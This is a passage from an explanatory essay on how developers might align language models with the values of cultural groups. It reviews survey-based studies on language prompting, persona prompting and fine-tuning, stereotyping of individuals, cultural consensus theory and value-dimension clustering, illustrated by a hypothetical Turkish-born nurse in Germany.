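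Consistency was the strongest predictor of alignment, but part of that link comes from the measure itself, because random answers can't correlate well with anything. Suppose a model's answers would correlate with the population's at 0.8 if both were free of noise, but the model's repeated answers correlate with each other at 0.25 and repeated samples of the human survey correlate at 0.75. The usual formula for noisy measurements then gives an expected score of 0.8 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.35. A model can therefore score low even when its answers, with the noise removed, would match the population's fairly well.

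### Steering a model by language

Liu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about language. They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option in 144 survey questions. They compared English prompts with prompts in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese, covering ten countries. They scored alignment on each question as 1 − W / (N − 1), where N is the number of options and W is the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn the model's distribution into the human one.

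The local language brought models closer to the country's answers in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The table shows the eight models' average scores for two countries.

| Prompt | China: English | China: Chinese | Germany: English | Germany: German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Told to answer as a member of the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Also shown five real results from the country | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

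Writing the prompt in Chinese helped about as much as naming China in an English prompt, and the same was true of German and Germany. Doing both helped more. For GPT-5, however, adding the local language to a prompt that already named the country raised the score by only 0.003 for China and 0.0001 for Germany. If other strong models behave like this, language will matter mainly when a system lacks information about the user's country.

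Liu and colleagues tested language as a stand-in for culture where it is most likely to work. They included only countries where the World Values Survey had interviewed people in a single language, which ruled out places like Singapore. This helped isolate the effect of language, but it excluded most of the people whom language would misclassify. Spanish was the only language in the study shared by more than one country. A Spanish prompt can bring a model's answers closer to those from Argentina, Chile and Uruguay at once, but it doesn't indicate which of these countries the user lives in.

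They also compared each language only with its own country. A stricter test would check whether German prompts bring a model closer to Germans than to, say, Japanese people. Without that test, some of the gain could be like mT0-XXL's in Arabic, which was larger for the wrong country.

### How much depends on the measurement

The two studies disagree less than they seem to because they make different comparisons. Rystrøm and colleagues compare weaker and stronger models in the same language, while Liu and colleagues compare the same model in different languages. Switching from English to Dutch could bring every model closer to Dutch values even if the newest model were no closer than the oldest.

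Their scores aren't comparable either. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a population choose the four options of a question, a model with no information about that population could predict 25% for each option and score 0.83 on Liu and colleagues' measure. If it did this for every question, it would rank no topic above any other, so the rank correlation would show no agreement. Scores above 0.8 are therefore less impressive than they look, and a gain of 0.02 can matter more than its size suggests. DeepSeek-R1's scores differed by only 0.11 between the countries it matched best and worst, the United States and Egypt. Asking the questions in Chinese raised its score for China by 0.03.

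Small gains are a problem if trivial changes to a question have larger effects. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

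Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues reproduced unequal preferences when the model had to favour one of two countries. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Liu and colleagues checked whether their results held when they shuffled the options, used fewer examples or altered the percentages in the examples. The countries' new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.97 or higher, which is good evidence that the same countries would rank near the top and bottom under another format. It doesn't show that a gain of 0.02 is reliable, because the correlation would be perfect even if a new format lowered every country's score by 0.05.

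Still, noise alone seems unlikely to produce gains in over 82% of comparisons. Language probably does move these models towards the majority in countries where nearly everyone speaks it, but current methods can't measure the size of the effect precisely. Translation also changes a question's wording, and surveys can't easily separate that effect from culture. Differences in measurement could explain why some studies find no effect. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues in which translation into Russian, Chinese and Turkish didn't bring Anthropic's Claude closer to speakers of those languages. That study inferred the model's opinions from its next-word probabilities instead of asking for percentages.

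Questions closer to real use might give clearer results. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) argue in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* that survey questions often elicit neutral or cautious answers, and they turn the questions into dilemmas about what to do. A developer could use the nurse's question about her mother in this way, giving the system the same facts in Turkish, German and English. The developer would then have to decide whether any differences in the advice are appropriate.

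## Groups defined by religion, class and other social categories

The nurse would probably describe herself by more than her country and language. Developers can also define groups by attributes such as religion, occupation, education, age or migration background. They can use these attributes instead of country, giving practising Muslims everywhere one alignment target, or combine them with country, giving practising Muslims in Germany their own. Using an attribute instead of country makes sense only if people who share it largely agree across borders, whereas combining it with country only requires that they differ from their compatriots.

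### Religion across borders

Religion is an obvious alternative to country for defining cultural groups, because the largest religions have taught similar things in many countries for centuries. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) tested this with World Values Survey answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. It grouped people by country, religious tradition and how religious they were, and measured the distances between groups with CFst, the share of variance that lies between groups.

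People who shared a religious tradition and had a similar level of religious commitment were more alike than people who differed in these respects, both within and across countries. This remained true when the researchers left out overtly religious values, and also when they accounted for demographic differences, government restrictions on religion, and the geographic and linguistic distances between groups.

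Country predicted people's answers better than religion did. In UBC Psychology's *Q&A* about the study, Norenzayan calls the differences between countries "much larger", while White gives the example of Buddhists in Thailand and China, who share some cultural traits. Together, the results suggest that Thai Buddhists typically have more in common with Thai Muslims than with Chinese Buddhists, but more with Chinese Buddhists than with Chinese Muslims. If so, an AI aligned with the values of Buddhists in general would suit Thai Buddhists less well than one aligned with the values of Thais in general, and one aligned with the values of Thai Buddhists might suit them better than either.

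How religious people are may matter as much as which religion they belong to. White and colleagues found that non-religious people in different countries also share values, and UBC Psychology reports that followers of the five largest world religions had quite similar values overall. *Religion and global cultural diversity*, a preprint covering 640,110 people in 117 countries, attributes much of the worldwide variation in religious traits to how strongly people engage with religion, whatever their tradition. This is partly to be expected, because devout people of any faith will say that religion is important. But a developer who records only "Muslim" groups devout Muslims with those who never pray.

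Religion also tends to coincide with other attributes. *A Threat to the Occident?* compares Muslim immigrants with Christian and non-religious natives in four Western European countries. In all four, the Muslims put the most weight on tradition, conformity and security, and the non-religious natives the least. Because only the Muslims were immigrants, migration or the country of origin could explain part of the gap. Muslims' support for these values was also particularly high in Sweden and somewhat lower in France and Belgium, which is another reason to use religion together with country.

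The case for replacing country with class or occupation is weaker than the case for combining it with social attributes. Income and education groups overlap more than countries do. Occupation did well in Taras and colleagues' analysis, but that analysis compared sample averages. In the European comparison by Wightman and colleagues, country and social attributes together predicted people's agreement with models better than country alone.

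### From survey answers to a persona

To build a target for a subgroup, a developer sorts survey respondents by the chosen attributes and summarises each subgroup's answers. The easiest way to make the model give those answers is persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person with stated attributes. This relies on what the model has already learned about such people, and the developer uses the survey only to check the result. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains an existing model further on examples that pair a persona and a question with the subgroup's answer.

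Tan, Liu and colleagues tried both in Singapore in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (April 2026). They used 214 World Values Survey questions that 2,012 people there had answered, and grouped respondents by one or two attributes from sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They counted a subgroup's answer to a question only if at least 30 members had answered it, which left 98 subgroups and 20,877 subgroup-question pairs. For each pair, they treated the subgroup's most common answer as the correct one.

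On 49 of the 214 questions, every subgroup had the same most common answer, or mode. Questions about religion divided the subgroups most, and questions about trust and social ties divided them least. When asked how much they worried about a war involving Singapore, women aged 35 and over most often answered "very much", while men of all ages and women under 35 most often answered "not much". Modes can exaggerate such differences. If 51% of one group and 49% of another choose the first of two options, the groups have different modes but almost identical opinions. Tan and colleagues therefore also compared whole distributions of answers, and questions about religion still divided the subgroups most.

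The prompt told the model that it was "a typical Singaporean" with the subgroup's attributes, such as Chinese and Buddhist. With this prompt alone, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the subgroup's most common answer 57.4% of the time, and seven small open models averaged 45.0%. The researchers then fine-tuned the small models on 50 subgroups and tested them on the other 48, which combined age with religion, age with ethnicity, or ethnicity with religion. None of these combinations had appeared in training. The small models' average rose to 62.4%, and the best of them, Sailor2-8B, improved from 35.6% to 72.0%.

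However, the models had already been trained on how Buddhists as a whole and Chinese Singaporeans as a whole answered the same 214 questions. The survey included 517 Chinese Buddhists, while no other ethnic group had as many as 30 Buddhists, so "Chinese Buddhist" was a new label for nearly the same people as "Buddhist". Combinations of age and religion were a harder test, but the training data also included the answers of the people in those groups. The result shows that a model can combine what it has learned about two attributes, but not that it can predict the values of people who were not surveyed.

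The fine-tuned models improved much less when they answered in their own words. Another language model compared their answers with GPT-4.1's and judged which better matched the subgroup's values. Fine-tuning raised the small models' average success rate by only 2.2 percentage points, and several individual changes were not statistically significant. This result is probably the more relevant one, since people usually want advice from a chatbot rather than a number from 1 to 10.

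### Who gained from fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, the models were better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans than at imitating older people, Malays or Indians. The table shows the average error for the seven small models, measured as the distance between the model's answer and the correct one, as a share of the scale.

| Subgroup (respondents) | Correct before → after | Error before → after |
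|---|---|---|
| Malay, aged 55–64 (46) | 39.7% → 55.2% | 0.313 → 0.215 |
| Malay, aged 25–34 (56) | 41.2% → 61.9% | 0.288 → 0.180 |
| Indian Hindu (109) | 44.3% → 66.9% | 0.285 → 0.155 |
| Chinese, aged 25–34 (252) | 48.5% → 67.7% | 0.239 → 0.145 |
| Chinese Protestant (327) | 49.4% → 67.0% | 0.242 → 0.144 |

Every subgroup in the table gained from fine-tuning, but older Malays, who started with the lowest share of correct answers, also had the smallest increase in that share. Tan and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced inequality between subgroups in the share of correct answers but increased it in the size of errors. The increase depends on their measure, which divides the gap between the best and worst subgroups by the worst subgroup's error. Younger Chinese people's error was 24% lower than older Malays' before fine-tuning and 33% lower afterwards, but the gap in points narrowed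 slightly, from 0.074 to 0.070. The models became more accurate for older Malays but are still less accurate for them than for any other subgroup in the table. This disparity remained even though the training data was balanced, with each of the 50 subgroups used for training supplying about the same number of examples.

Before fine-tuning, some models refused up to 6.66% of questions, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. Fine-tuning removed most or all of these refusals. A developer who fine-tunes a model to represent a subgroup's views on wife-beating may therefore be undoing another developer's safety training.

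### Too few people in each combination

Tan and colleagues combined at most two attributes, and even then many pairs were too small. The age, religious and ethnic groups in their data could form 81 pairs of the kind used for testing, but only 48 of these had at least 30 respondents.

More attributes make this much worse. Suppose a developer groups people by sex (2 categories), age (4), education (5), religion (6) and migration background (3). This gives 2 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 720 combinations, so a survey of 2,000 people would average 2.8 respondents per combination. Even if all combinations were equally common, about 45 would have no respondents by chance. Some are far more common than others, so many more would have none.

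Three respondents reveal almost nothing about a subgroup, because the share who agree with a statement can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A sample of 30 is better but still unreliable. If 55% of a subgroup agree, there is about a 23% chance that most of a random sample of 30 will disagree, which would give the subgroup the wrong target. Tan and colleagues found that the most common answer led just as clearly in small subgroups as in large ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because a majority that arises by chance can look as clear as a real one.

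A developer would need roughly 384 people in each combination, or 276,480 in total, to estimate each subgroup's share to within about 5 percentage points. That is more people than White and colleagues had for 88 countries combined.

### What pooling can repair

Statistical pooling estimates the values of small groups from what larger groups have in common. The simplest version assumes that each attribute shifts the average answer by the same amount, regardless of the other attributes. The developer then needs one baseline and 15 adjustments (1 for sex, 3 for age, 4 for education, 5 for religion and 2 for migration background), and so uses the 2,000 respondents to estimate 16 numbers instead of 720. Wightman and colleagues found that, in Europe, such additive predictions did nearly as well as more flexible ones, though they predicted people's agreement with models, not the values themselves.

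Partial pooling lets a subgroup depart from this pattern if it has enough data:

estimate = w × the subgroup's own average + (1 − w) × the average predicted from its attributes

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of respondents in the subgroup. The standard deviation σ measures how much individuals within the subgroup differ, and the standard deviation τ measures how far subgroups' true averages lie from the predictions. Suppose σ is 2 points on a ten-point scale and τ is 0.5, so σ²/τ² is 16. If the pattern predicts an average of 5 but three respondents average 8, w is 3/19 and the estimate is about 5.5. With the same average from 30 respondents, the estimate would be about 7, and with 300 it would be about 7.8.

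The developer can then weight the estimates by census counts. If graduates make up half of the survey's Muslims but only a quarter of the country's, weighting keeps graduates from having too much influence on the target for all Muslims.

Pooling reduces random error, but it also makes small subgroups look more typical than they may be. If those three respondents belong to a community whose true average is 8, the estimate is wrong by about 2.5 points, and the developer can't tell this from the data. Pooling also can't recover the views of people the survey didn't reach, such as immigrants who don't speak the interview language well enough to be interviewed. Even if it worked perfectly, it would still give a subgroup's average rather than any member's opinion.

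### The typical member and the actual person

Tan and colleagues counted a model as correct when it gave the subgroup's most common answer. If 40% of the subgroup chose that answer, a model with a perfect score would still be wrong about the other 60%. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, September 2026) instead compared models with individual people. Seven models answered 55 questions for each of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, first with no information about the person and then with a profile listing the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.

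The researchers measured agreement as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's. To see whether the model was replacing the person with a typical group member, they did the following for each attribute:

1. Find the group's median answer to every question. The resulting list of medians is the group's centre.
2. Measure how far the person's real answers are from that centre, and how far the model's answers for that person are from it.
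3. Count the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the centre than their own.

They call this share the homogenisation rate. The rate was about 50% when they replaced the model's answers with those of another random member of the group, so a higher rate means the model portrays people as more typical than they are.

The researchers also tested whether a conversation would work better than a profile. Another model played each person in one conversation about careers and one about investment, mentioning the same attributes. The last column of the table averages the results for the two topics.

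| Model | Agreement: no information → profile | Homogenisation rate: profile | Homogenisation rate: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 → 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 → 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 → 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 → 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 → 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 → 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
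| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 → 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Profiles improved agreement in five of the seven models, but GPT-5.1, the newest, gained only 0.029. For four in five people, its answers were more typical than the person's own. In six of the models, answers within a group varied only 49 to 75% as much as real people's answers. Five models also exaggerated the differences between groups.

A model can have a high rate without handling the profile badly. If it is told only that someone is a 57-year-old clerk in Europe, its best guess is close to what such people usually answer, and a model that always gave the group's median would have a rate of 100%. Some of the pull may also be towards answers that are common among people in general. To check, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rates. For five models, the real labels gave significantly higher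 rates than the shuffled ones on all six attributes. This is good evidence that the models respond to the group, though the group may not explain the whole excess over 50%.

A low rate isn't necessarily good either, because random answers also tend to lie far from a group's centre. The researchers think this explains Llama-3.1-8B's 28%. The same problem affects their more hopeful conclusion that conversations partly reverse stereotyping. All seven rates fell, and in 80 of people's real conversations with chatbots, three of four models also moved away from the group's centre. But in the simulated conversations, GPT-5.1's agreement with the person fell to 0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investment, below the 0.584 it achieved with no information. Three other models also agreed with people less after either conversation than with no information. These models' answers became less typical of the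 group without becoming more like the person's, perhaps because talking about investments reveals little about someone's views on family or religion.

In a small additional test, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 both the profile and statements based on the person's real survey answers, such as that the person strongly values family. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers consider this preliminary, but it suggests that a system could store a user's actual opinions and still use them mainly as clues to the user's group.

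### The nurse as a combination of attributes

This membership rule would describe the nurse as a practising Muslim woman who was born in Turkey, lives in Germany and works as a nurse. Suppose that 6% of the 2,000 adults in a German survey are Muslim, that half of these are women, and that a quarter of the women are in her age group. That leaves 15 people. If one in 20 of them is a nurse, the expected number of nurses is below one, even before accounting for birthplace or how often they pray. If the developer requires at least 30 respondents per group, her group might be Muslim women in Germany, which leaves out her work and her life in Izmir.

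With pooling, the developer could keep all the woman's attributes. On a ten-point scale of whether adult children should care for their parents at home, the German average might be 5.0. The developer might add 1.5 for being a practising Muslim, 0.5 for being born in Turkey and 0.2 for being a woman, and subtract 1.0 for working in healthcare. These hypothetical adjustments give 6.2, so the system would lean towards advising her to keep her mother at home. But if the scores of people with her attributes have a standard deviation of 2 around that figure, more than a third of them lean against home care.

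The system would also need a way to learn these attributes. A question about care homes doesn't reveal the nurse's religion, and she may not want to state it. If the system infers that she is Muslim because she writes in Turkish, the developer is using language as a proxy again.

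## Groups found by statistical analysis

Developers who group people by religion or occupation choose the attribute first and then look at how the members answer. Other researchers start with people's answers or behaviour and look for people who resemble one another, regardless of nationality or religion. In principle, this could put the nurse in a group that has no census category. Taras and colleagues identified latent classes this way, but each set of classes covered only one value dimension.

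### Grouping places by what people click on

Obradovich, Özak and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans*, compared 225 countries and territories using the totals that Facebook gives advertisers, the same source as in the study of migration and food. Besides what people declare and like, these totals reflect what they click on and download, where they are, and what they do on other websites that carry Facebook's advertisements. The researchers took these steps:

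1. Collect nearly 60,000 interests, each of which has the same identifier in every language.
2. For each country or region, calculate the share of users who have each interest.
3. Compare every two places by the cosine distance between their lists of shares.
4. Treat each place as its own cluster, then repeatedly merge the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters (Ward's method). The result is a tree in which similar places share a branch.

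Cosine distance depends on the relative popularity of interests, not on how many interests people have overall. Suppose football and cricket are the only interests. In country A, 40% of users like football and 10% like cricket. In B the shares are 20% and 5%, and in C they are 10% and 40%. The distance between A and B is 0 because football is four times as popular as cricket in both. The distance between A and C is 0.53.

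The tree looks sensible on the whole. Germany is next to Austria, India is next to Bangladesh, and Brazil is close to Portugal. Puerto Rico, a US territory, is closer to the Latin American countries than to the United States. Japan is oddly placed in the main tree, which covers only countries with World Values Survey data, but it appears alongside China when the researchers include all 225 places.

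Obradovich and colleagues checked their distances against distances based on World Values Survey answers in 69 countries. The correlation was 0.54, so each measure accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. They think the Facebook data cover more aspects of culture, because summarising 80% of the variation takes 29 statistical components for the interests and only 11 for the survey. They may be right, but 60,000 interests would have more varied patterns than a short questionnaire even if many of them had little to do with values.

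Almost every European region had interests most like those of another region in the same country. Catalonia, for example, was more like every other Spanish region than like France or Italy. The two exceptions were Flanders in Belgium and Donegal in Ireland, both near borders that changed in the 1830s and 1920s. Germany's regions formed two clusters that roughly follow the old division between East and West. These results fit the finding that towns resemble other towns in their country. However, people in one country also watch the same channels, shop at the same chains and follow the same football league, which would make their interests similar even if their values weren't.

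The advertising categories introduce a bias of their own. Facebook chooses which interests to list, leaves out topics it bans, such as sex and hate speech, and has no data on people who don't use it. Clicks are also hard to interpret. The researchers point out that time spent on religious websites doesn't show how important religion is to a person.

A more basic problem for a developer looking for a membership rule is that the method grouped countries and regions, not people, because Facebook supplied only totals. It can show that Cologne resembles Düsseldorf, but not that the nurse resembles a forum member in Brazil. The data do allow comparisons by age and gender, though these too are categories that somebody chose beforehand. In 18 countries, the researchers found that larger differences between regions went with smaller differences between men and women.

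### Inferring shared answers from agreement

Cultural consensus theory works with individuals and addresses a common problem in fieldwork, where an anthropologist gets conflicting answers and doesn't know which are right in that culture or who knows the right ones. The anthropologist James Boster had this problem when he led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, so he took agreement with others as a sign of knowledge.

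Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, turned this idea into a formal method. They assume that one set of correct answers applies to everyone in the sample, that people answer independently, and that all questions are equally hard. In their model, each person either knows an answer or guesses without favouring any option.

Let Dᵢ be the probability that person i knows an answer, and L the number of options. Two people give the same answer whenever both know it. If at least one of them is guessing, they match one time in L. The share of questions on which they should match, M, is therefore:

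M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

Solving for the product of the two people's knowledge corrects their agreement for guessing:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1)

For true-or-false questions, the corrected value is 2M − 1, so two people who agree on 82% of the questions get 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. If they are equally knowledgeable, each scores 0.8. But one could instead know all the answers and the other 64% of them, and a single pair is not enough to tell which is the case.

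A third person resolves this. Suppose Ayşe, Berk and Can answer many true-or-false questions about what people in their town consider proper.

| Pair | Observed agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ayşe and Berk | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Ayşe and Can | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Berk and Can | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying Ayşe's two corrected values and dividing by the value for Berk and Can gives the square of her score, 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. She therefore scores 0.9, Berk 0.8 and Can 0.6. With more people, pairs outnumber unknown scores and no set of scores fits every pair exactly, so the researchers use factor analysis to find the scores that fit best.

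Factor analysis also tests the assumption that everyone draws on a single set of answers. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern of agreement that factor accounts for. If the assumption is true, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and everyone's score on the first factor should be positive.

Finally, the method infers the answers, giving more weight to people with higher scores. Suppose one person with a score of 0.8 says "true" and another with a score of 0.2 says "false". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "true" is now about 86%.

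Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students and 40 general-knowledge questions with known answers. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second was 2.71. The scores they calculated from agreement among the students alone correlated at 0.93 with the scores from the answer key, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. It missed a question about the film *Spartacus* because most students wrongly believed its star was called Burton. With only four students, two of them weak, it still got 37 right.

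The differences between people's scores are less reliable than these results suggest. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* examines whether they reflect real differences in knowledge. If all 41 students had known exactly half the answers, luck in guessing would still have given their scores a standard deviation of about 0.11. The standard deviation of their actual scores, graded against the answer key, was 0.19, so luck could explain about a third of the variance.

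The theory is also risky to use for values. Romney and colleagues warn that the questions must concern shared beliefs and not personal preferences, but most values surveys ask for people's own opinions. The nurse knows what people in Izmir expect of a daughter, so she would score high if a researcher asked her what people there consider right. If the researcher asked for her own opinion, she might score low because she disagrees, and the method would treat her disagreement as ignorance.

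### Populations with more than one set of answers

Researchers often accept that a sample shares one culture if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second, but this threshold is only a convention. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) applied a version of cultural consensus theory to eight datasets, on subjects such as trivia, art and skin lesions. Four had ratios below 3, and the model still performed well on such datasets. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (2016) proposes instead measuring how much better the inferred answers and scores predict people's responses than guessing does.

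A sample can also pass the test when it contains two cultures. Suppose it consists of two equally large camps that disagree on a share q of true-or-false questions, and all members know their own camp's answers equally well. Apart from sampling error, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is then (1 − q) / q.

| Questions on which the camps disagree | Ratio of eigenvalues | One culture by the usual rule? |
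|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | Yes |
| 20% | 4.0 | Yes |
| 25% | 3.0 | Just |
| 40% | 1.5 | No |

The devout and secular halves of a town could therefore disagree on one question in five, including what to do about ageing parents, and still count as one culture. Minorities are even easier to miss. Suppose a tenth of the sample disagrees with the rest on 40% of the questions, and everyone knows 80% of their own group's answers. The ratio would be about 9.5, which looks like strong evidence of a single culture. Members of the minority would score about 0.18, so they would look like poorly informed members of the majority.

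One extension of the theory looks for several sets of answers. The older approach uses the eigenvalues to decide how many cultures there are. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) objects that this assumes a fixed, finite structure and needs data with few gaps. It proposes a model that estimates the number of cultures from the answers, and applies the model to people's judgments of AI. The model starts from a stick-breaking process, which is like breaking a random piece off a stick for the first culture, then a random piece off the remainder for the second, and so on without limit. With one common setting, the expected shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Fitting the model to the data then moves people between cultures and leaves most of the possible cultures nearly empty. The analyst no longer fixes the number of cultures, but the setting still affects how readily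 the model adds another.

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends this to items that nobody in the sample has rated. A neural network supplies a numerical description of each item, and the model learns how each subgroup's shared beliefs relate to these descriptions. It then predicts the subgroup's beliefs about new items. The method reportedly works even when each person has answered few questions, which matters for chatbots because their users rarely fill in questionnaires. It still needs testing on moral disagreements, where the neural network's description of a dilemma may be biased towards one side.

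### How language models represent consensus

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Krishna Pothugunta and John Lalor used consensus theory to test whether language models reproduce both a country's typical answers and how much its people agree. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, how someone from each of ten countries would answer 146 World Values Survey questions in twelve domains. They asked each model in six wordings, which gave them 60 sets of answers per country.

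They fitted the theory separately to the people and the models, then compared the two. In the table, "match" is the share of questions on which both had the same consensus answer after rounding. "Extra agreement" is the share of variation that the first factor explained among the models minus its share among people. A positive number means the models agreed with each other more than people did. The less diverse countries are Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands, and the more diverse ones are Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States.

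| Domain | Match: less / more diverse countries | Extra agreement: less / more diverse countries |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.23 |
| Religious values | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.15 / 0.20 |
| Economic values | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.08 / 0.14 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 / 0.44 | −0.31 / −0.03 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually found the right consensus but overstated its strength. On science and economics, they agreed with each other on answers that often weren't the human consensus. This second error is worse for developers, who could easily mistake agreement between models for evidence that the models are right. On happiness and well-being, the models failed to reproduce the strong agreement among people in the less diverse countries.

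That last failure may have little to do with values. The example questions for the domain ask how often a person's family has gone without food, medicine, cash or shelter, or felt unsafe at home. If most people in Germany and Japan answer "never", that reflects living standards. The low match on science is also partly due to the scale, which has ten possible answers, while the corruption questions have four. An error of the same size relative to the scale is therefore more likely to change the rounded answer on the science questions.

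The extra agreement is easier to believe, but the study's design contributes to it. The researchers asked every model about "someone" from a country, which invites a typical answer, whereas people in a survey answer for themselves. They also counted each model six times. Khan and colleagues had shown that such results can depend heavily on wording, so it helps that Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed each wording separately. They found that the domain mattered more than the wording.

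They also treated the models as additional respondents. People had the highest average scores in five domains, including social values and migration. In some other domains, certain models scored higher, meaning their answers were closer to the national consensus than the average citizen's. The researchers rightly warn that this doesn't mean the models know the culture better.

Consensus theory can search for groups, but this study used countries as its groups. It classed countries as single-culture or multi-culture by the probability that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups, based on figures from around 2000. Germany's probability is 0.17, so it counts as a single culture, and the nurse would be one German respondent among many. Grouping Germans by their answers might reveal more than one culture. With only five countries of each kind, the study had little chance of detecting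 differences between the two kinds. After correction for multiple tests, they differed significantly only in the extra agreement on happiness and well-being.

*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study that used the theory to compare whole countries. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries, in nine domains such as religion, food and currency, and examined which countries had similar answers. The models treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine were unique, although neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes. They had apparently learned national dishes as labels for countries. The researchers also had 80 people rank the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. These people also put national dishes near currency,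 but they expected convenience food to vary much less, so the models' error is clearest for convenience food.

### Positions instead of membership

A developer can also describe people's values without dividing them into groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) did this in a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise personal autonomy.

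The researchers showed each participant 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, instead of asking about values directly. Each request had four possible replies. Two represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the normal reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. For example, a traditional reply to someone struggling with a loss might mention the support of their faith, while a secular reply might mention that healing takes time. Choosing a secular reply counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and the researchers averaged these scores to get the participant's position. They scored self-expression in the same way and left out choices of the Llama reply.

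In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers were in each of the four corners, such as traditional with self-expression or secular with survival. This is further evidence against giving everyone in a country the same target. A developer could treat the nurse as traditional on the first dimension and individualist on the second without deciding whether that makes her Turkish or German.

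Some of this variety is probably chance. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of requests, each participant saw about seven per dimension. Someone who picked among the three prepared replies at random would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A population with no real preferences would therefore also gather near the middle and spread into all four corners. Real differences surely contribute too, but we can't tell how much from the spread alone. Splitting each participant's choices into two halves and comparing the two scores would help estimate this.

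The researchers also gave the requests to 21 models and had another model judge the replies. In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expression corner, and they matched only 41% of people's positions. Even this figure overstates the match in one respect, because it counts everyone at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions, including people more secular than any model. But the models' scores averaged all the requests and so had less random variation than people's, which somewhat exaggerates the difference in variety. Chance can't explain why all the models lean the same way, though.

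This uniformity makes it harder to learn what people prefer from their choices between a model's replies, because people can't choose a kind of reply they aren't shown. When models produced four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Zhang and colleagues instead told the model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", which raised these figures to 60% and 53%. In their experiments, models trained on choices from the more varied sets learned all four kinds of values far better.

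They used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people who live in the same five countries but are separate from the survey's participants. Half of these people completed at least 26 conversations, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared requests. To find groups, a researcher needs many choices from each person to place that person, and shared requests to compare that person with others.

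### What the analyst still chooses

With all of these methods, the researchers' choice of questions can determine who is grouped together. Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions about religion and family and ten about work. The nurse agrees with her cousin in Izmir on nine of the religion and family questions and five of the work questions. She agrees with a German colleague on four and nine, respectively. Overall, she is closer to her cousin, by 14 answers to 13. If the questionnaire had twenty questions about work instead of ten, and she agreed at the same rates, she would be closer to her colleague, by 22 to 19.

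The groups also depend on who is included in the data. Japan's neighbours in the Facebook tree changed when the researchers added more countries. If a survey includes only a few people of Turkish origin, a method that looks for large groups would probably assign them to the nearest one. Surveying more of them might reveal a separate group.

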